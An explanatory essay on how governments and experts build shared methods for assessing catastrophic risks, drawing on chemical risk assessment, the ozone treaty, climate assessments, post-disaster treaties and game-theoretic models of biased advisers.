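# How societies build shared methods for assessing catastrophic risk before acting on it

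## What a shared risk assessment is

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin people on a national or global scale. The usual examples are severe pandemics, large asteroid impacts, reactor accidents and nuclear war, and some researchers add harms from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments often have to decide whether to spend money or restrict an activity to guard against such an event before it has ever happened. The people who would pay for prevention and the people who would suffer from the disaster rarely want the same policy, and they tend to disagree about how large the danger is. A shared method is a procedure that people who disagree about policy still accept as the way to settle what the risk is.

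Researchers define "catastrophic" differently. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for events that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or alter humanity's future course in a way that still allows recovery. It calls the 10 per cent figure arbitrary and notes that other researchers have proposed 25 per cent. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of humanity, which is about a hundredth of the lower threshold. A threshold that high leaves almost no cases to learn from. A wider definition can include COVID-19 and a bad reactor accident, which governments have had to assess.

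### Why counting past events fails

Assessors estimate the risk of ordinary hazards by counting how often they have occurred. Rechard's *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types* traces this practice to the seventeenth century, when the Dutch government often lost money on the life annuities it sold to finance public works. Tables of deaths, such as the one John Graunt made for London in 1662, showed how often people died at each age. An insurer could calculate its average loss by multiplying that frequency by the benefit it would have to pay. Average loss is still a common measure of risk.

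Estimating a risk by counting past events requires many events, and catastrophes are rare. If a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance that it runs for fifty years without one is about 95 per cent (0.999 to the power of 50). If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, that figure is 99.5 per cent. A clean fifty-year record is nearly as likely in both cases, so an observer cannot use it to tell which is true, although one risk is ten times the other. Even with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the record would stay clean about 60 per cent of the time. Older records help only where conditions have stayed the same, and a new technology has no older records.

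Societies used to learn how to manage a risk as accidents accumulated. In 1838 the US Congress required tests and inspections of steamboat boilers, but explosions continued as before because nobody had the data or experience to know which tests were necessary. An Illinois engineer named Guthrie then prepared a report at his own expense. Congress used it to pass a more effective law in 1852 and set up an agency with Guthrie as its first administrator, as Rechard recounted. Each explosion killed a limited number of people, and others could learn from it. Learning this way is impossible or unbearably harmful when a single event could kill millions. Stauffer and colleagues argued that present institutions are still suited to events of known frequency and manageable severity.

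The average loss is also a poor summary of a catastrophic risk. A one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but few governments would treat them alike. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required assessments of radioactive waste, where the uncertainties are large, to give the whole distribution of possible consequences. These refinements rest on three questions that Kaplan and Garrick posed in 1981: what can happen, how probable is it, and what would the consequences be? When assessors can't answer these from past records, they have to rely on other sources, such as animal experiments, computer models, specialists' judgement or, in reactor studies, the failure rates of components. Using these sources involves choices that competent people make differently.

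### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

The standard account of those choices is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. It came out of a dispute about chemicals in the 1970s, when US agencies acted against substances they suspected of causing cancer, among them saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Manufacturers who found the rules onerous and others who thought the delays callous both attacked the agencies' estimates. Congress ordered a study, and the Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, gave the work to a committee of fourteen that included a trade unionist and an employee of a chemical company.

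The committee separated risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessors estimate how likely a harm is, how large it would be and how uncertain both figures are. Risk managers decide what to do about the assessed risk, and may properly weigh costs, politics and values. For a chemical, the committee divided assessment into four steps. Assessors establish whether the chemical causes the harm (hazard identification), how the chance of harm changes with the dose (dose-response assessment) and how much of the chemical people encounter (exposure assessment). They then combine these findings into a statement of the risk and its uncertainty (risk characterisation).

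The committee knew that the separation is less clean than it sounds. In *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' book, it identified 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where an assessor has to choose how to read the evidence. For example, the assessor must decide whether a benign tumour should count as much as a malignant one, and which mathematical curve to use to estimate the effects of low doses in people from the effects of high doses in rats. Several curves fit the rat data about equally well but give different results at low doses, where no feasible experiment can check them. The largest animal study at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to measure the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 per cent, whereas regulators cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

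One example in the chapter shows how much the choice of curve matters. Analysts used three models on the same data to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. An agency that used the last figure would allow ninety times the dose of an agency that used the first.

An assessor who wants to err on the side of protecting health will pick the more cautious option, and that preference is a value judgement within the assessment. The National Research Council committee accepted that such judgements could not be removed. It objected to their changing from case to case, with cautious assumptions for a substance the agency wished to ban and lenient ones for a substance the economy needed. It proposed that agencies adopt "inference guidelines", in which they choose among methods in advance, write down their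 choices and apply them to every substance, with room to depart from them when there is unusual evidence. With guidelines in place, nobody has to argue the same general question again in each case, and firms can anticipate what the agency will do. The committee also recommended independent scientific review and a standing board to revise the guidelines. It rejected proposals to move assessment into a separate organisation, because a new office would not improve the data and might answer the regulators' questions too late.

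The EPA says it has built the book's principles into its practice ever since. But the four steps begin with a chemical that has already been chosen, and they leave open who decides what to ask about it. In 1996, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* addressed that gap. It argued that an assessment has to get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning that the analysis answers the questions the decision depends on. The people affected by the decision should therefore help frame the problem from the start, and an organisation that wants to exclude them should have to justify doing so. The committee blamed some of the worst risk decisions on large analyses of a problem that some of the parties did not recognise as the relevant one.

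The National Academies committee discussed the objection that including outsiders in technical meetings causes delay and confusion. It answered that routine decisions can follow a standard procedure and that representatives can stand in for large groups. It also insisted on protecting the analysis from political pressure to bias the findings. Affected parties help choose the question and the assumptions that fill gaps in the data, and they may criticise the results, but they may not dictate them. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who had sat on the 1983 committee, went further. In *The Risk Game* (1997), he described risk assessment as a game whose rules people must negotiate for each problem, because the concept of risk itself contains value judgements that go beyond probability and consequences. Someone who doubts that claim can still accept a weaker one, supported by the nitrosamine figures,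 that the rules cannot be derived from the data alone and somebody has to choose them.

### The parts of a method

A method that opposed parties can share has to settle six things.

- A question, which says what event is at issue, where, and over what period.
- A measure, such as deaths, a yearly probability, or a grade like those that health agencies give to pandemics.
- Rules of evidence, which say what observations count and how to reason beyond them. The Red Book's inference guidelines are rules of this kind.
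- A way to state uncertainty. *Understanding Risk* asked assessors to say whether doubt comes from chance, from ignorance, or from disagreement about theories or values.
- Named assessors, whose competence and interests others can check.
- A link to decisions. The firmest link is a trigger, a level of assessed risk, fixed in advance, at which a named action follows.

A hypothetical case shows what happens without shared methods. A country has forty dams of the same design, each 25 years old. In those 1,000 dam-years, no dam has collapsed, and engineers have twice caught a serious leak in time. The ministry gives this record to two teams and asks them how dangerous the dams are.

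Team A thinks the ministry is asking for the chance that a given dam collapses next year, and it counts only actual collapses as evidence. It finds none and reports a risk too small to measure. Team B thinks the ministry wants the chance that at least one of the forty dams collapses within fifty years. It counts the leaks and accepts the engineers' judgement that one such leak in ten ends in a collapse. Two leaks in 1,000 dam-years then imply one collapse in 5,000 dam-years. Forty dams over fifty years make 2,000 dam-years, so Team B reports a chance of about one in three.

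Neither team cheated or made an arithmetic error. Much of the gap arises because they answered different questions. If Team A had counted the leaks as Team B did, it would have announced 1 in 5,000, which is Team B's one-in-three estimate expressed for a single dam in a single year. Neither team said how uncertain it was. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a thousand dam-years without a collapse are compatible with a yearly rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, fifteen times Team B's figure. If the ministry strengthened every dam with a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, Team B's estimate would mean work on all forty dams and Team A's would mean work on none. Teams should agree on the parts of an assessment before the results come in, because afterwards each side can see which choice favours it.

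### What makes people use an assessment

Agreement on procedure does not guarantee that anyone will act on the result. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied why decision makers take up some scientific advice and ignore the rest, using cases from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that advice needs to be credible, salient and legitimate, and repeated the finding in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Advice is credible if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, salient if it is relevant to a decision they actually face, and legitimate if they regard the process behind it as unbiased and fair to their interests and values.

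The 2002 paper distinguishes the three with a simple story. When one scientist advises one official, the advice is useful only if it bears on a decision the official has to make. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must judge which to believe. If a second official with different concerns joins them, each official will want to know who set the agenda.

An assessment that is weak in any one property can fail even if it is strong in the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that did not much interest its intended readers, the governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, prioritized credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries soon questioned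 the lack of scientists and perspectives from their countries.

Clark, Mitchell and colleagues stressed in *Information as Influence* that all three are judgements by an audience, and that audiences differ. Most ministers cannot check a climate model, so they judge its credibility by who took part, how the work was done, and whether the same people have been right before. A track record is a weaker guide for catastrophic risks, because the predicted event seldom happens and so the prediction is seldom tested. A false alarm, meaning a warning that is not followed by the harm, can damage the assessors' reputation even if the evidence at the time justified the warning.

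Efforts to strengthen one property can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. If scientists exclude officials to avoid that suspicion, they may answer questions nobody in government is asking. Keeping sceptics and unconventional experts off a panel may protect its credibility with mainstream scientists but give those excluded a reason to call the process unfair. Widening the membership can make the process fairer but shift the subject away from what a particular minister needs to know. These conflicts are not inevitable, and Cash and colleagues also described cases where wider participation raised credibility by bringing in local knowledge. The organisers of the US National Assessment of Climate Change had regional groups help set the agenda before a more select body of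 experts did the analysis.

The evidence for this scheme comes from comparative case studies, mostly about the environment and natural resources. Mitchell's *Global environmental assessments* (2006), a volume of such comparisons that includes *Information and Influence* (Mitchell, Clark and Cash, 2006), found the same three properties important across global environmental assessments. These studies explain why some assessments are influential, but an influential assessment can still be wrong, which is a reason to keep the rules of evidence and the statement of uncertainty separate from the question of who finds the process acceptable.

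### Who takes part

The usual parties to a shared risk assessment are scientists, government agencies, firms, campaigners and, when a danger crosses borders, rival states. Most are interested actors, meaning they gain or lose depending on how large others judge the risk to be. A firm whose product is under suspicion gains from a low estimate, and a campaign group that raises money to fight the product may gain from a high one. Agencies have budgets and reputations to defend. Scientists may depend on grants for work on the danger, or on the industry that creates it. A state that restrains itself while a rival does not may lose money or military advantage, so it has reason to distrust an estimate from the rival's experts. Such interests can lead parties to exaggerate or minimise how large or certain a risk is. An interest does not make a party's evidence false, and the firm that built a system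 or the people who live beside it often know things that no independent panel does.

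## Whether governments wait for an agreed assessment before acting

Building a shared method takes years, and interested actors can fight over every part of it. The effort would clearly be worthwhile if governments could not act without one. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk".

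Agreement on a catastrophic risk could affect government action in three ways, which need to be tested separately. It might be necessary, so that governments never act without it. It might be sufficient, so that they always act once they agree. Or it might only make action more likely and better aimed. A single counterexample would disprove either of the first two. The third is harder to establish, because nobody can rerun events without the assessment. Much of the argument depends on one case, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

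### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer is a thin scattering of ozone high in the atmosphere. It absorbs UV-B, a kind of ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals dating from the 1930s. They are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the treaty's former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that CFCs had passed all the customary industrial tests, but nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up.

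In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying emissions from NASA rockets, proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. There seemed to be very little chlorine there, but a year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a source. Rain and chemical reactions remove most gases from the lower atmosphere, but not CFCs, which drift slowly upwards until radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

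Molina and Rowland had reasoned from other people's measurements, and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Industry fought their theory. Pielke (2026) recounts in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* that in 1975 a public relations group for the chemical industry sponsored an American speaking tour by Richard Scorer, an atmospheric scientist at Imperial College London, who called the theory "pompous claptrap". The United States acted anyway. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. A ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays followed in 1978.

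International controls did not follow. Edward Parson, who has written the fullest history of the treaty, described ten years of deadlock in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), partly because nobody could show that large cuts were feasible. Two 1979 studies, by the Rand Corporation and a National Academy of Sciences committee, estimated that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25 and 50 per cent respectively, whatever the price. Both supported the industry's position, and advocates of cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut them. The danger also seemed to be shrinking. According to Pielke, the Academy's projection of ozone loss over a century fell from 11–16 per cent in 1979 to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1983.

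The European Community led the opposition abroad. Benedick attributed its position to a few large producers, among them Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, and said that his delegation once found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. In March 1985 governments did sign the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation and research, but it contained very little about emissions, according to ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history.

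NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had already launched an international assessment in 1984 with two United Nations bodies, the German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. The assessment's chair, whose recollections Gibson (2015) published, declined to say whether he favoured regulation because he thought a personal position would conflict with running a neutral process. But when a senator asked him directly at a hearing in 1985, he suggested a global freeze on CFCs with a cut of about 20 per cent.

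In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs announced that it would accept international controls. Formal negotiations opened three months later. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC use.

### What the assessment changed

Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, argued that authoritative assessments gave scientific claims a power to change what governments and firms did, which even well-known and well-verified claims lacked by themselves. The chronology is consistent with this argument, since Molina and Rowland's hypothesis had been in print for more than a decade, and Congress had held many hearings on the subject, without producing any international limit. Governments agreed on one within about two years of the assessment. Benedick, looking back, likewise called an accepted common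 body of data and analysis the prerequisite for a settlement among governments whose opening positions had looked irreconcilable. One plausible explanation is that a negotiator can answer a single paper with another, but the Community's negotiators could not easily dismiss as American science a report that their own Commission had helped to sponsor.

However, other things also changed in those two years, including the industry's interests, and their effects are hard to separate. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics that reviewed past disasters and near-disasters, holds that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, already had profitable alternatives and so had turned from an opponent into a supporter. According to Pielke, DuPont had identified a replacement for its Freon coolant by 1976 and patented a way of making it by 1980. Benedick recalled that the treaty's targets were beyond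 the best technology then available and that the race for substitutes began after the signing. Both accounts can be true, because a patented process still has to be developed into a product, and a firm had little reason to do that while customers could keep buying CFCs.

In 1985, after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay, Antarctica, had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites had given no warning because, according to Benedick, scientists had programmed the computers to discard readings far below what the models predicted. This rule for screening evidence, fixed in advance, failed because the models had not predicted such a large loss.

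In September 1987 nobody had established the cause of this "ozone hole", so it did not give negotiators proof that CFCs were destroying ozone. Most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural origins. When the EPA proposed its rule to carry out the treaty, it explained that it had in effect assumed the hole had nothing to do with CFCs. Thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the available measurements of UV-B at ground level showed a decrease. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions.

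Research aircraft were flying over Antarctica while negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol. About two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986. It attributed both this decline and the Antarctic hole to CFCs and related chemicals, whose danger the models behind the treaty had underestimated.

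Pielke concluded from this history that political action came well before scientific consensus. His article is a polemic against a US reference manual for judges, which described science leading to consensus and consensus to policy, and the dates support him on that point. They weaken Parson's argument less, because the aerosol ban was one country's decision about the one large use of CFCs that was easy to replace, and the Vienna Convention imposed no cuts. Binding international cuts came after the assessment. The assessment gave governments a common statement of what scientists knew and where they were still guessing, though it did not prove that CFCs were destroying ozone. Negotiators who shared that statement could weigh the cost of cuts against the risk of waiting.

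Parson's case is stronger for the years after 1987. A chapter of his book, *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), describes how the new findings led to wider calls to eliminate the chemicals altogether. The findings also showed that governments had chosen the wrong target. Ozone over Antarctica had begun to collapse once chlorine passed about two parts per billion, and by 1988 chlorine had reached three and was still rising. Holding it steady would have made the hole permanent. For the ozone layer to recover, governments had to bring chlorine back down to two, which they could not do by halving the use of chemicals that last for decades. Assessments in 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 informed successive changes to the treaty, according to NOAA, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90.

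One of the treaty's expert panels assessed technology, the subject on which the 1979 studies had been discouraging. Its organisers recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs and, until 1990, excluded the producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction. The engineers knew enough about one another's fields to catch inflated claims, and had a motive to do so because their employers' interests differed. The panel repeatedly reported that firms could make deeper and faster cuts than people had believed, and its estimates were usually right or a little cautious. Use of the chemicals fell by 95 per cent in about fifteen years.

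According to Parson, these engineers took part because their companies already faced a 50 per cent cut and needed help meeting it. Firms that expected to block any controls had put little serious effort into earlier studies. Governments had decided on the cut with incomplete evidence, and that decision led to a better assessment, which then supported stricter decisions.

### Agreement without matching action

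Agreement on an assessment is not enough to make governments act quickly. Climate policy has moved more slowly than ozone policy, even though governments have assessed the climate more thoroughly than perhaps any other danger. The climate assessments were partly modeled on the ozone assessment. During the 1980s, a small, largely self-selected group of scientists produced the international assessments of climate change. In 1987, Benedick recommended that the United States propose a larger and more formal body, arguing that governments would find its conclusions more credible. Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, which was also why environmental groups feared it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988.

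The IPCC, which does no research of its own, has teams of scientists review the published literature chapter by chapter. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts in several rounds, and the authors record a response to every comment. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on the wording. The procedure is slow and lets any delegation argue for softer wording, but a government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily disown it.

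The panel also defines the terms it uses for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. It uses a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to show how much evidence supports a finding and how well that evidence agrees. These terms let readers follow the panel's judgement from one report to the next. In 1995 the panel wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. By 2007 it thought it very likely that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal.

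Governments signed a framework treaty on climate change in 1992 and set limits for industrial countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Yet in 2023 the world emitted over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. So agreement on the risk is not enough to bring emissions down, at least not on any timescale that matters for the problem. Many countries have adopted climate policies, however, and emissions might have grown faster without the reports, though nobody can measure by how much.

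The main reason for the difference is cost. A modern economy could give up CFCs and keep its refrigerators, but fossil fuels ran most of the world's industry and transport. DeSombre's subtitle to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) calls the ozone case "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular", which is a good reason not to treat it as a template. Parson argued that governments would readily agree on large precautionary cuts, despite remaining doubts about climate science, if cutting emissions became clearly cheap and easy.

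Parson also thought the IPCC had made matters worse by using the same procedure to assess the atmosphere and ways of reducing emissions. Academic and government scientists are the right people for the first task, but the panel also relied mainly on them for the second, and few experts from industry took part. About fifteen years after Montreal, he judged the resulting reports too broad and vague to help anyone decide what to do. Governments had a trusted assessment of the size of the danger, but a weak one of what they could do about it and how much that would cost.

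### Action after disasters

Governments have often acted on a risk without an agreed estimate of it, because something terrible had just happened. Political scientists call these focusing events. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, applied the term to sudden, rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of at the same time. Officials cannot then choose when the subject comes up, and people who have long pressed for a change suddenly have an audience. Wilkinson and colleagues, drawing on his work, added that these shocks change how leaders judge the consequences of inaction and can overcome vetoes, though only until attention moves elsewhere.

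Governments do not strictly need an agreed assessment before they act, and the clearest example is their response to the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union admitted to an accident only under Swedish pressure. Within five months, governments had concluded two binding conventions, one requiring states to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders and the other on assistance. They did this during the Cold War, without first having to agree on how probable a reactor accident was. A near miss has had a similar effect. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests without any agreed estimate of the chance of war.

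Most disasters have not led to strong international agreements. The Option Space compared several "warning shots", its field's term for events that make a larger future danger vivid without being globally catastrophic themselves. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led about 140,000 people to leave their homes and changed American regulation, but it produced no treaty, since almost no radiation escaped and none of the harm crossed a border. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. Earlier outbreaks of SARS and Ebola brought calls for better coordination but no new treaty. After COVID-19, governments spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement that has no direct means of enforcement and does not include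 the United States.

The Option Space drew from this record five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing institution that can convene states, clear attribution of the cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests, and a ready remedy. The International Atomic Energy Agency met the first condition after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, both blocs trusted its experts, and its staff could draft treaties.

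Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar list from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. They emphasised how leaders frame the event, whether someone has legitimate authority to respond, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and existing central banks and finance ministries understood its mechanism. Stricter international rules for banks followed. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

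These lists of conditions are plausible, but they were drawn from a few famous cases, the same ones they are used to explain. The Option Space called its findings a rough map and warned against using them to predict. Both reviews were written with AI in mind, but The Option Space doubted that an AI accident would meet its conditions, because investigators might be unable to tell whether the model, its operators or an attacker had caused the harm.

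Clear attribution deserves more attention than the other conditions because it supports part of what Wilkinson and colleagues claimed about shared assessments. A disaster with an obvious cause can take the place of an assessment. After Chernobyl, nobody could seriously dispute that a Soviet reactor had spread radioactive material over Europe, so governments agreed on the facts even without an agreed forecast. They did not agree on the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the quarrel over it made cooperation harder.

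Reacting to a disaster is a poor substitute for assessing the risk beforehand when the first disaster could kill millions. Some harms also appear too late to reverse quickly. Even after factories stopped making CFCs, those already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades. Governments acting in haste tend to address only the failures that have just embarrassed them. The two conventions adopted after Chernobyl dealt with the Soviet Union's silence about the accident and the need for outside help, but neither would have made a reactor safer. Governments can also act hastily because a threat resembles an earlier disaster. In 1976, the United States began vaccinating its population against an influenza pandemic that did not occur.

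### Whether more science makes disputes worse

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, made a more basic objection in 2004, arguing that more research can make an environmental controversy worse. Nature is so complicated that different disciplines can study different parts of it and all produce sound results. A scientist who studies how an inserted gene behaves inside a crop plant and one who studies how the plant spreads through a landscape may both do good work and leave opposite impressions of the danger. People who disagree about values can each choose the findings that suit them, and every new study gives them more to choose from. Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity". He concluded that the parties should bring their conflict of values into the open and settle it through politics before they turn to science for help.

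Pielke found that better research did not bring the two sides of the ozone dispute closer together. As the Academy's estimates fell, opponents of regulation cited the lower figures as a reason to wait, while supporters cited the remaining uncertainty as a reason for caution.

That describes the years of deadlock well. But Sarewitz's argument is about the supply of research, and a shared method limits how freely the parties can pick from it. In a joint assessment, scientists have to present the convenient and inconvenient findings together and explain how they fit. People also can't always settle their values first. How much someone would pay to protect the ozone layer may well depend on whether the expected loss is 2 per cent or 16 per cent, and they need an assessment to find out.

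Climate change shows how far this reply holds. The IPCC's reports have made it hard for a government to deny that human activity is warming the planet, and much of the argument between governments is now about who should cut emissions, how fast and at whose expense. These disputes are about money and fairness, as Sarewitz would expect, and a scientific panel cannot settle them.

### The claim that survives

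An agreed assessment makes action more likely when the cost of acting is bearable and doubt about the danger is a major reason governments hesitate. Both were true of CFCs by 1986. When cost is the obstacle, as with fossil fuels, a better estimate of the danger has less effect, and governments may learn more from a good assessment of the remedies.

There is better evidence that assessment helps governments set better targets. Without the 1988 findings, they could have met their goal of a 50 per cent cut and still left the Antarctic ozone hole in place. Assessment matters most for dangers that build up unseen or would be catastrophic even once, because no accident will show that a target was wrong in time to correct it. Governments can agree on enough to act without having proof. At Montreal they still disagreed about much of the science, but they shared enough of it to decide that waiting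 was the greater risk.

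## How exaggeration and minimisation damage an assessment

Governments could build a treaty on the ozone assessment because they believed its authors had reported what they knew. But the people who know most about a danger often have a stake in how it is assessed, and they may exaggerate or minimise it. A listener who believes them will then misjudge the danger. If the listener knows about their stake and discounts everything they say because of it, the accurate parts of their reports are lost too.

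### What a biased adviser can still convey

The standard analysis of this loss is an economic model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, an adviser knows the level of some risk, *x*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener doesn't know *x* and wants to believe the true figure. The adviser wants the listener to believe *x* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Each is worse off by the square of the gap between the listener's final belief and the belief they wanted the listener to hold. The listener knows *b* but cannot check *x*, and the adviser faces no penalty for a false statement.

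Exact figures are useless under these conditions. Suppose the adviser sees a risk of 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, so the adviser wants the listener to believe the risk is 0.6. If the listener takes reports at face value, the adviser will report 0.6. If the listener expects this and subtracts 0.1, the adviser will report 0.7, and the listener will have to subtract 0.2. No discount stays correct, because the adviser will exaggerate more to offset it.

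Rough statements can remain credible. Sobel and Crawford showed that in any equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only which interval *x* lies in. The listener then takes the midpoint of that interval as its estimate. An adviser who sees a risk on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, because otherwise it would misreport cases just beside the boundary. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, the two midpoints are equally far from what the adviser wants only when *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

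Each interval must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest of *N* intervals has length *L*, their total length is *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be greater than zero, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With *b* = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages are possible. The intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the listener can learn only whether the value is below or above 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, two messages are no longer possible, and the listener learns nothing from the adviser.

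| Bias (*b*) | Most messages the listener can believe | Typical error that remains (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

In this model, an adviser who exaggerates does not mislead the listener on average, because the listener allows for the bias. But the listener learns less precise information, which hurts the adviser too. At *b* = 0.1 the adviser's average loss is about 0.041, whereas it would be 0.010 if the adviser could commit to telling the truth. An interested party can therefore have a selfish reason to want an assessor whom others trust.

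A minimiser has the opposite effect to an exaggerator. If the adviser wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 too low, the boundary moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and the two credible messages become "above 0.7" and "below 0.7". The upper interval is now the narrower one, so a warning from a known minimiser indicates the risk fairly precisely, while reassurance could mean anything from no danger to a serious one. With a known exaggerator, reassurance is the more informative message.

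Real advisers may have to face the same audience again, and a listener can check at least some of their claims. Both make honest advice more likely, but the model leaves them out. In the model, the listener also knows how biased the adviser is and in which direction. A listener who doesn't know this may take a distorted figure at face value.

### Hearing advisers with opposite stakes

Asking a second adviser might repair the loss. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) extended the analysis to two advisers who both know the true figure and speak publicly, one after the other. They found that the value of consulting both depends on whether they want to push the listener in the same direction.

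If two advisers both want to push the listener's estimate upwards, the more biased one adds nothing. Krishna and Morgan give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. A listener who hears only the less biased adviser can tell which of four intervals the true value lies in, with an average squared error of 0.0083. When both advisers speak and both messages affect the listener's estimate, the error in the best equilibrium they found is 0.0247, about three times as large. Each adviser knows the other is listening, and the first to speak can shade the truth, expecting the other to go along. By this reasoning, a ministry gains little from inviting a second trade association from the same industry or a second campaign group with the same aim.

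Advisers with opposite biases can keep each other honest. Suppose a minimiser speaks first, followed by an exaggerator who wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 above the true risk. The listener announces that it will accept the minimiser's figure unless the exaggerator gives one at least 0.2 higher, in which case it will accept the exaggerator's. If the true risk is 0.5, the exaggerator wants the listener to believe 0.6. If the minimiser truthfully says 0.5, the exaggerator gains nothing by objecting, because the lowest figure it could get accepted is 0.7, which is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. If the minimiser says 0.45 instead, the exaggerator will object and get 0.65 accepted, which leaves the minimiser worse off than if it had told the truth. The listener learns the exact figure whenever the true risk is below 0.8. Above that level the method fails, because the exaggerator would have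 to give a figure greater than 1 to challenge a truthful minimiser.

The arrangement also fails if an extremist speaks last or if both advisers are extremists, which in this version means having a bias of 0.5 or more in either direction. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version of the paper, added that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. All these results assume that the advisers know the answer, which they usually don't when the risk is catastrophic. A listener who hears two confident opponents may then learn only that they disagree. The ozone treaty's technology panel, whose engineers could catch one another's inflated claims, came closer to the conditions under which debate can bring out the truth.

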